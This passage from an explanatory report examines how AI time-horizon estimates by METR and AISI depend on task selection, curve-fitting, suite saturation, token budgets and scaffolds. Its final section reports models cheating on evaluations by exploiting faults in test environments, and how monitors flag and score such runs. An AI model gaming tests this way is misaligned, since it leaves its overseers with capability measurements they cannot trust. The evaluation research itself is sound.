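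This means METR's existing figures can stand, but it doesn't show which kind of curve is typical of real work. Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in the same way as their own and got a curve four times as steep, even after removing the shortest tasks. Errors in their workers' time estimates could explain the gap only if the median error were 5.5-fold, which they consider implausible. They suspect the kind of task matters more, because METR's software problems mostly have a definite right answer, while office tasks are open-ended. The tasks in their study were self-contained and limited models to answers of 700 words, so they may not include some of what makes long projects hard.

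### Is a doubling always the same amount of progress?

A more general objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Someone who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast, but a player with twice another's chess rating is not twice as good. A benchmark score or a horizon can show which model is better, but not by how much.

A commenter made this argument under *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post about weaknesses in METR's suite, using three models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored about 66% on the suite, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. A sceptic could say that a year of enormous investment raised the score by less than ten percentage points. On METR's scale, the time horizon tripled, but few people would call a programmer who passes 75% of the tasks three times as good as one who passes 65%.

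The two descriptions differ because the suite's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length. Equal gains in the score therefore multiply the horizon by about the same factor, so steady growth in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon. A METR employee who joined the discussion in a personal capacity gave much the same explanation. Treating horizons as amounts of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 of about 12, so the gain of about 7 hours from a single model update would count as more progress than all earlier AI research combined.

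METR's researchers have good replies to part of this. One of them replaced the success curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth, so the trend does not come from their choice of curve. Human time is also a real quantity with equal units, even if ability isn't. Another researcher argued that time naturally grows exponentially with complexity, because a complex task consists of several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. The researcher also said that a model with twice the horizon need not feel twice as good, and guessed that it might speed up long tasks by only a factor of 1.2.

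The objection therefore counts against the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every few months, which METR does not make. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of when models will complete a particular kind of task, since those only require a trend that stays regular on some scale. It matters most for claims that progress is speeding up, because whether a curve bends upwards depends on the scale. Models may move from 10-minute to 20-minute tasks faster because that step is easier, not because they are improving faster.

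### Errors in the human times

Even if the scale is sound, the task lengths on it are noisy. As noted earlier, most single timings are accurate to within a factor of three, and most expert estimates to within a factor of four. METR found these error sizes by comparing the times of people who completed the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with times it measured later. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many long tasks have no human timings to average.

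Random errors in estimates of task length don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Suppose a task is listed at 20 hours. Its true length could be 10 hours or 40 hours. The suite contains far fewer 40-hour tasks than 10-hour ones, so an overestimate is more likely. The longest listed times are therefore too long on average, which overstates the abilities of the models that pass those tasks.

METR estimated the effect in two ways. It first reduced every listed task time above 8 hours to exactly 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so they cannot be mainly due to gross overestimates of how long a few very long tasks take.

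The second method adds further random errors to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizons without any errors. It reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Because it mainly lowers the newest models' horizons, the correction makes the trend less steep. The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR doubled the amount of random error for Opus 4.6, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%.

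The 80% horizons err in the opposite direction. Noise in the listed task times makes them too low, by perhaps 20%, because when a task's listed time is too short, a model's failure on it can look like a surprising failure on easy work. METR found this bias consistently across models, so it should distort the slope less. The bias may be relevant to AISI, which uses 80% horizons for its main cyber estimate and relies on expert estimates for most of its task lengths.

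### A handful of tasks can move the newest models

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of its statistical assumptions. A suite often has few tasks near a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models advanced in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours but none of the six that took two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such tasks, in which case its 59-minute horizon partly reflected the tasks' subject, not just their length.

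Running each task more times adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run. So when a new model can do one more long task than earlier models could, the pass rate on that task often goes from 0% to 100%.

Developers could have trained on 34 of the suite's 228 tasks, deliberately or by accident, because those tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

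Almost all of the drop comes from a few machine learning research problems. One involves training a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 never managed and Opus 4.6 managed every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Models do well on these problems by repeatedly improving a measurable result, which Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at on other tasks. METR concludes that the scores are probably genuine and that the drop shows how strongly a few tasks can affect one model's result.

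In the earlier eight-model example, a 40% drop in the last model's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 4.7 months to 5.3. Using only private tasks and also correcting for errors in task lengths reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, and a drop of that size would lengthen the example's doubling time to 5.7 months. That horizon is still just inside METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which begins at 5.3 hours, so neither choice of tasks is clearly wrong.

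### Other fields

METR's July 2025 study found that doubling times differ widely when the tasks come from different fields. Time horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months in software, science questions and mathematics competitions. Horizons for operating a computer by sight grew at a similar rate but were much shorter, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved the slowest by far, at about 0.6 doublings a year in METR's summary, or one every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

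These figures are rougher than METR's own software trend. For many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score for each model, so it assumed a b of 0.6. Where the true b is higher, this exaggerates the growth in horizons. METR had more detailed data for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the assumption produced a steeper trend than that data did. Many of the human times were estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

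The choice of benchmarks could also bias the comparison. Researchers tend to build tests that are easy to score and that models may soon be able to pass. METR thinks this may favour fields where models improve quickly soon after a test comes out. It also expects benchmark tasks to be generally easier than real work in the same field.

More recent results also suggest that the software trend applies only partly elsewhere. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, found that models took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success was less closely related to human time. Models still found many tasks of under 30 minutes hard because they had trouble reading the screen and using the controls. In office work, Mertens and colleagues found that success fell clearly with task length in about half of the 22 job families they studied, including management and engineering,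 but showed no clear relationship with it in the rest, including law and healthcare. In those fields, a policymaker would learn almost nothing from a doubling time about how quickly AI is improving.

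## What happens to the estimate when models pass the hardest tasks?

Evaluators can only estimate a horizon if the model fails some of the longer tasks. METR's January suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and the longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes 12 hours. In early 2026 the leading models began to pass tasks close to those lengths. Once a model passes nearly all the hardest tasks, the suite is saturated, meaning its results no longer put an upper bound on the estimate.

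Scores on a saturated benchmark usually bunch near the top. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep rising after saturation, but its error bars grow much wider.

### Why the estimate depends on failures

METR chooses the horizon h and the steepness β that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the curve makes the model's actual results. Each task contributes

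w · [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where S is the share of runs the model passed, p is the success rate on the curve, and w is the task's weight. Raising h raises p on every task, so passes always favour a longer horizon and only failures favour a shorter one. If a model passed the whole suite, a longer horizon would always fit better and the calculation would have no answer.

Near that point the horizon depends heavily on β. If a model passes a share q of tasks of length T, a curve through that result has a 50% horizon of

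h = T · (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

The table applies this formula to tasks of eight hours.

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon if β = 0.6 | 50% horizon if β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 60% | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours | 37 hours |
| 90% | 311 hours | 92 hours |
| 95% | 1,082 hours | 211 hours |

The choice of β changes the horizon by a quarter at a success rate of 60%, but more than threefold at 90%. Passing one more task out of 20 raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, which more than doubles the horizon in either column.

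When a model fails few long tasks, the estimate of β, the steepness of the curve, depends more on the short ones. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a β of 0.9 implies about one failure in 370 attempts at a one-minute task, while a β of 0.6 implies one in 53. With a β of 0.9, one failed one-minute task lowers the log-likelihood more than eight times as much as one failed 12-hour task. A few careless mistakes on easy tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

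### The three horizons of Claude Opus 4.6

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected the error in its curve-fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The software had been maximising

C · (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10, instead of the log-likelihood alone. The second term penalises steep curves. Most models have enough failures on long tasks to keep the 50% point roughly in place when the curve flattens, but Opus 4.6 did not. METR has left the term in its code with C at 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

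In the same review, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on a task under 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is much steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours, and the two horizons together imply a β of at least 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for the real results. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the suite's upper limit.

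An update that only made Opus 4.6 more careful would therefore have looked like a step backwards on METR's main chart. In the earlier eight-model example, lowering the last model's time horizon from 12 hours to 9 lengthens the doubling time from 4.7 months to 5.0.

The choice of long tasks matters even more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the original figure of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. This also explains why the published interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, stretches so far upwards. When evaluators resample the tasks at random, any one task is missing from about 37% of samples. If a model has failed only two long tasks, both are missing from about 13% of samples. The top of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of samples exceed, so if a model has failed three or fewer long tasks, the top comes from samples that contain none of those failures.

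Moving the last model in the example from the bottom to the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 would shorten the doubling time from 5.7 months to 3.4. METR's corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was still twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. This made progress look much faster, but Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact, and the width of the interval supports his conclusion.

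### Other curves

METR tried eleven other ways to turn the results into a horizon. Three of them show how the assumptions differ:

- The fixed-slope logistic curve has one β for all models, so one model's slips can't flatten its own curve much.
- The curve with a reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. It allows for occasional failures on trivial tasks, which people also make.
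- The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails. It treats failing a task as the model's "death" at some point along the way.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Most of them lower the 50% horizon, by up to 35%. Other models' results generally change less.

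METR compared the methods by hiding one group of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking its predictions on the hidden group. The fixed-slope curve predicted best on both of METR's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in their reanalysis, where the fixed-slope curve beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. With this curve, METR's results imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. Correcting for noise in the human times lowers that estimate by only 6%, compared with 36% for the standard curve's estimate.

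When the slope β is fixed, the best-fitting h is the one that makes the weighted number of predicted passes equal the weighted number of actual passes. A failure on a one-minute task then lowers h no more than a failure on a ten-hour task with the same weight. The 80% horizon also becomes a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, so both give the same doubling time. But a common slope hides real differences in reliability between models, such as the possible one between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

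These comparisons favour the fixed-slope curve within the range of the suite. They can't show which curve is right for 60-hour tasks, because METR had no tasks that long to hold out. METR also tried a local regression, which follows the results without assuming an overall shape. When METR added random errors to the task lengths, this curve sometimes never fell to 50%, so it gave no horizon. Giving no horizon may be the most accurate result for a model that is too capable for the suite to measure.

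### Claude Mythos Preview and the six longest cyber tasks

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with an estimated 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such tasks would pass one to four of the five about 94% of the time, giving a measured success rate anywhere from 20% to 80%.

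The figure in "16 hours or more" is the limit beyond which METR does not trust its suite to tell models apart. It is consistent with an interval that starts at 8.5 hours, because the interval allows for chance in which tasks were selected. The data don't rule out a true horizon of nine hours.

AISI had the same problem, with fewer long tasks. Its cyber suite has six tasks that take eight hours or more, and it has only a few human timings for them. In its tests, Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed its cap on how much text the model could use. Without the cap, success rates across the suite are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. Its published figures therefore depend on the cap, which causes some of the failures.

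Passing six out of six tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model's true success rate on long cyber tasks were 80%, it would pass six randomly chosen ones about 26% of the time. At 61%, it would still do so about one time in 20. Six tasks are therefore too few to show whether the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is closer to 8 hours or to 80.

The evidence still supports AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview is far above the earlier trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With a doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about 45 minutes by April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out. Even an 80% horizon of a few hours would be well above that, so saturation mainly makes it hard to tell how far above the trend the model is.

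### What to do with a point known only as "at least"

An analyst who fits a trend line has to decide how to treat a model whose horizon has no reliable upper limit. One option is to leave it out. Another is to enter it at the lower bound, as if the suite's limit were the result. A third is to treat the point as censored, the statistical term for a value known only to lie beyond some limit. A censored fit scores each candidate line by how probable it makes a result at or above the limit. The point contributes

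log Φ((m − L)/σ)

to the log-likelihood, where m is the line's value on the model's release date, L is the limit, σ is the typical scatter of models around the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All three quantities are in doublings.

Suppose the first seven models in the eight-model example are exactly on a 4.7-month trend, and the last model's true horizon is four times the trend value. The suite can show only that the last model's horizon is at least twice the trend value.

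| Treatment of the last model | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 4.7 months |
| Enter it at the lower bound | 4.1 months |
| Censored, σ of half a doubling | 3.9 months |
| Censored, σ of one doubling | 3.7 months |
| True horizon, if it were known | 3.6 months |

Leaving the model out excludes it for doing well, which biases the trend towards slow progress. Entering it at the lower bound keeps some of the evidence but has a worse effect when several models reach the limit. If all eight models were on the trend but the suite could not measure beyond the sixth model's horizon, the last two would be entered at that horizon. The estimated doubling time would then lengthen to 6.1 months, and progress would seem to slow because the suite had no harder tasks. The censored fit is closest to the truth here, but it depends on σ, which an analyst can only estimate roughly from so few models.

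The lower bound can also make a result look more ordinary than it is. On METR's trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to about 16.5 hours in the two months before Mythos Preview. A point entered at 16 hours therefore looks like steady progress, even if the true horizon is 50 hours.

When AISI recalculated METR's software trend, adding Mythos Preview changed the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This is reassuring up to a point. AISI used 80% horizons, which are much shorter than 50% horizons and fall where the suite has many more tasks. But the 80% horizon also varies most with the choice of curve, and AISI did not vary the curve. For its own cyber suite, AISI has not published a doubling time that includes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

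### The models that came later

Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's updates to the chart ended with Mythos Preview in May. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown about 2.8-fold between then and METR's new evaluations in November. METR doesn't explain on its results page why each of Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 is missing, but it publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it is confident in, and a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

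METR continued to test new models in other ways. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model passed some tasks that no public model had passed in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit without more hard tasks that were ready to use. METR still judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend improvement, partly because of a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success, a weakness that a suite of pass-or-fail tasks can easily miss.

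By the autumn METR was relying even more on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Such evidence can support a judgement that one model is better than another, but it does not give a point on a trend line, and some of it comes from the company whose model is being evaluated.

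### Longer tests

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR reports that after its January revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

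Doubling the length of a task doubles the cost of timing people on it. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the minimum cost of timing one person on a 160-hour task at $8,000. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task, or nearly $1 million for 30 tasks. Few experienced programmers can take several weeks away from their jobs, and some of those who do will fail the task, so their times can't be used.

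Lee expects tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours to keep the method useful for at least a couple more years. That fits METR's older doubling time of about seven months, since horizons would then take 26 months to grow from 12 hours to 160. If horizons double every 131 days, they would reach 160 hours in about 16 months, and designing and timing the tasks would take up some of that time.

METR's self-contained tasks also resemble real jobs less as they get longer, because the goals of work that takes weeks often change along the way. One METR researcher expects long tasks to become exponentially harder to build and to time, and less valid, until the original method is no longer worth maintaining. He considers other measures more promising, such as how much AI speeds up research, but many of them would not be measured in human hours.

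METR and the research group Epoch AI have already built one set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate existing software. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. A METR employee said that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development, and that its tasks were less representative than those in the main suite.

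METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues still acknowledge in their title that the relevant abilities are "getting harder to measure". The open-ended tasks will probably take longer to saturate, because models did poorly on some of them. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. But a task that every model fails can't be used to rank the models either, so a suite also needs tasks of intermediate difficulty.

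AISI is building harder tests as well, including some with active cyber defences. It already has two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. On a 32-step attack on a corporate network, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On the other range, which no model had completed before, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10. These scores can still rise, but AISI does not calculate time horizons from the ranges because it has only two.

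## How much do compute budget, tools and the treatment of cheating matter?

Evaluators run a model in a scaffold, set a token budget for each attempt and decide which successes count. A model's time horizon therefore depends on the test set-up, and a different set-up can change it by as much as a year or more of progress would. Scaffolds have made the least difference so far. Token budgets matter a great deal for cyber tasks, and in June 2026 the treatment of cheating left METR without a usable time horizon for one leading model.

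### Fixed and flexible token budgets

AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and accepts that this understates what they can do. On its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that even more would improve performance further, especially for recent models.

METR instead tries to give each model enough tokens. It sets a limit for each evaluation and checks afterwards whether the limit was high enough. The limit per attempt was 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last limit was so high because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens for each action, so the same number of tokens doesn't always allow the same amount of work.

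AISI's horizons measure what models can do with a capped number of tokens, while METR's measure what they can do when tokens are not the main constraint. A model that does the same work with fewer tokens will therefore improve on AISI's measure but not necessarily on METR's.

The compute budget can matter more than a new model does. In Lyptus Research's cyber study, according to The Decoder, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months.

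Large token budgets are also cheap enough to be realistic. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI with the security firm Irregular, reports that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the $50 an hour that METR pays programmers, $10 buys 12 minutes of human work. Evaluators' costs are high because they run many tasks several times each.

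Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost first falls because more attempts finish, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants value for money, but it can be too small for hard tasks that a determined attacker would pay more to complete. About 8% of AISI's tasks in the study were not solved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

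### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap affects them most. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any model had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and followed a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c · tᵃ

Here t is the human time, c is a constant, and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the formula allows, since a 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour but is given roughly 1,000 times as many tokens, so they are best read as a loose illustration.

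If a task that takes a person t hours uses about c·t^a tokens, a model with a budget of B tokens can finish tasks of up to about (B/c)^(1/a) hours. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, should raise this limit 20-fold if a is 1 and 72-fold if a is 0.7. When AISI made this change, the 80% horizon of the best models rose only about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14. This suggests that something other than tokens probably limited the estimate at the larger budget, such as the models' ability or the lack of longer tasks in the suite.

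One of AISI's cyber ranges is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, and AISI could not have told which of them were able to complete the attack with a larger budget.

### Extra tokens help in some fields and not others

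*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far these results extend beyond cybersecurity. The AISI-led team ran six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work whenever a run grew too long for the model's memory. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition they were told whether each answer was right.

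The table shows the average gain when the team raised the budget from the top of the usual range for published evaluations to the team's own limit.

| Benchmark | Field | Token budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
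| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the comparison starts from the typical budgets for those two benchmarks, which are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's starting budget was tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it is based on only 12 problems.

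McFadyen and colleagues also drew on earlier AISI data for cyber tasks. All ten models they examined on 71 short hacking problems were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the corporate network range, three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. The study uses a generous definition of "still improving", which includes any model whose score is rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

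Feedback can matter as much as the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. In all the cyber tests, models learned when they had succeeded. That is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but it would be much less realistic for a research question with no answer key.

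Evaluators can also split a budget among several shorter attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Splitting the full budget ten ways raised the HealthBench success rate from 50% to 78%, but the FrontierMath rate only from 63% to 65%. METR counts each attempt separately, so its horizons don't measure what someone could achieve if they could try ten times and recognise the attempt that worked.

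### How a cap changes the slope

Like a uniform error in the human times, a cap that lowered every horizon by the same factor would not change the slope. Write g for the number of doublings that a model's horizon gains when the budget rises from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Then

log₂(horizon at 50 million) = log₂(horizon at 2.5 million) + g

If newer models have a larger g, the line at 50 million tokens is steeper, and the capped line understates the pace.

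AISI found this pattern in models released in the year before its July study, for which the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the capped doubling time were 4.7 months, as in AISI's February estimate, the doubling time at the larger budget would be 2.9 months. That difference would require g to grow by about 1.5 doublings a year. The best models rose from 2 hours to 14 with the larger budget, which is a g of 2.8, so a model from a year earlier would have gained only about 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.4.

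The task-level results of McFadyen and colleagues suggest why. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed, and on four the gains were concentrated on harder tasks. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. On FrontierMath, extra tokens stopped helping the two oldest models earlier than they stopped helping most later ones.

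But on four of the six benchmarks, including the cyber problems, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. A fixed cap therefore gives newer models credit for their efficiency, but it also hides their success on tasks that need a long time. AISI notes that newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The direction of the bias in AISI's cyber trend is well supported, but the 60% figure is imprecise. In May, AISI still couldn't calculate horizons without the cap. Its July estimates used a modified curve-fitting method, and the resulting 14-hour horizon is longer than the suite's longest task in May, which was 12 hours. The steeper line therefore depends most on the models the suite measures least well.

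For software, the effect appears much smaller. When METR (2026) raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's preliminary horizon barely changed. In November 2025, METR had found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly from tokens beyond 5 million. These results suggest that differences in budget between models did little to distort METR's trend through 2025. They are weaker evidence about 2026 models, which can attempt longer tasks and may make better use of a large budget.

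*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also found that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. But the larger models in its data gained more from each token on long, hard tasks. Extra tokens were also an inefficient substitute for a larger model. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power needed about 25 times as much computing power at the time of use to perform equally well. A token cap set safely above the point where one generation of models levels off can therefore still be too low for the next.

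McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation of models at the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. An evaluator who raises the budget only for newer models will make progress look faster than it was at any one budget.

### METR's scaffolds and the developers' own tools

In its January 2026 revision, METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its in-house software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. METR ran five models on its old tasks with both to see how much the change mattered.

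| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | 50% horizon with Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

When METR compared the scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better with Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. Sonnet 4.5's one-third rise was not significant, and a few different results on long tasks could explain it.

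The changes don't follow a clear pattern over time, so they affect the slope less than they affect individual horizons. GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 came out about 18 months apart, and a line through just those two models gives a doubling time of 3.6 months with Vivaria and 3.3 months with Inspect. On METR's new tasks, o3's horizons with the two programs differed by only three minutes.

A more common objection is that METR's scaffolds are too basic, and that models would do better in the coding tools their developers have spent years improving. METR's ReAct scaffold is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe, its more elaborate scaffold, has one copy of the model suggest a strategy before each step, other copies propose actions, and still others rate those proposals. In February 2026, METR compared both scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

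Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled the results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. An earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a horizon below one hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, although the two tests did not use exactly the same tasks.

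The developers' tools mostly serve people who check in during the work, whereas METR's tasks allow no human help. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

No scaffold is best for every model. METR's preliminary results favoured ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. METR normally chooses a scaffold for each model by testing on a small, separate set of tasks before it runs the main suite, which prevents it from keeping whichever final score is higher.

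These tests make it unlikely that better tools would have changed METR's 2025 figures much, but they leave some room for error. The METR researcher who ran them doubted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 adapted to coding, would more than double GPT-5's horizon, but even a doubling equals about four months of progress on METR's recent trend. The measured slope would be too shallow if newer models increasingly depended on their developers' own tools, because METR's general scaffolds would then hold back the newest models most. METR's comparisons up to Opus 4.5 show no sign of this, and METR plans to repeat them as new models appear.

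### Runs in which the model cheats

A scoring program can record a success even when the model did not do the work. METR calls a run cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method the task forbids. METR uses language models and keyword searches to help flag runs for its staff to review, and it normally marks cheating as failure.

Counting cheating runs as failures made a moderate difference in November 2025. When METR checked 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its monitor flagged 27, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating, or about 4% of the runs. Marking those 14 as failures lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from 10 hours to 6.

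METR also removed seven tasks that the model seemed to have failed because the tasks were faulty. This raised the model's horizon by 28%, but it raised GPT-5's by the same proportion, so it would hardly affect the slope of a trend. Cheating is more likely to distort the slope, because some models cheat much more often than others.

By June 2026, the rule for scoring cheating determined the estimated time horizon. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, and it calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

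| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

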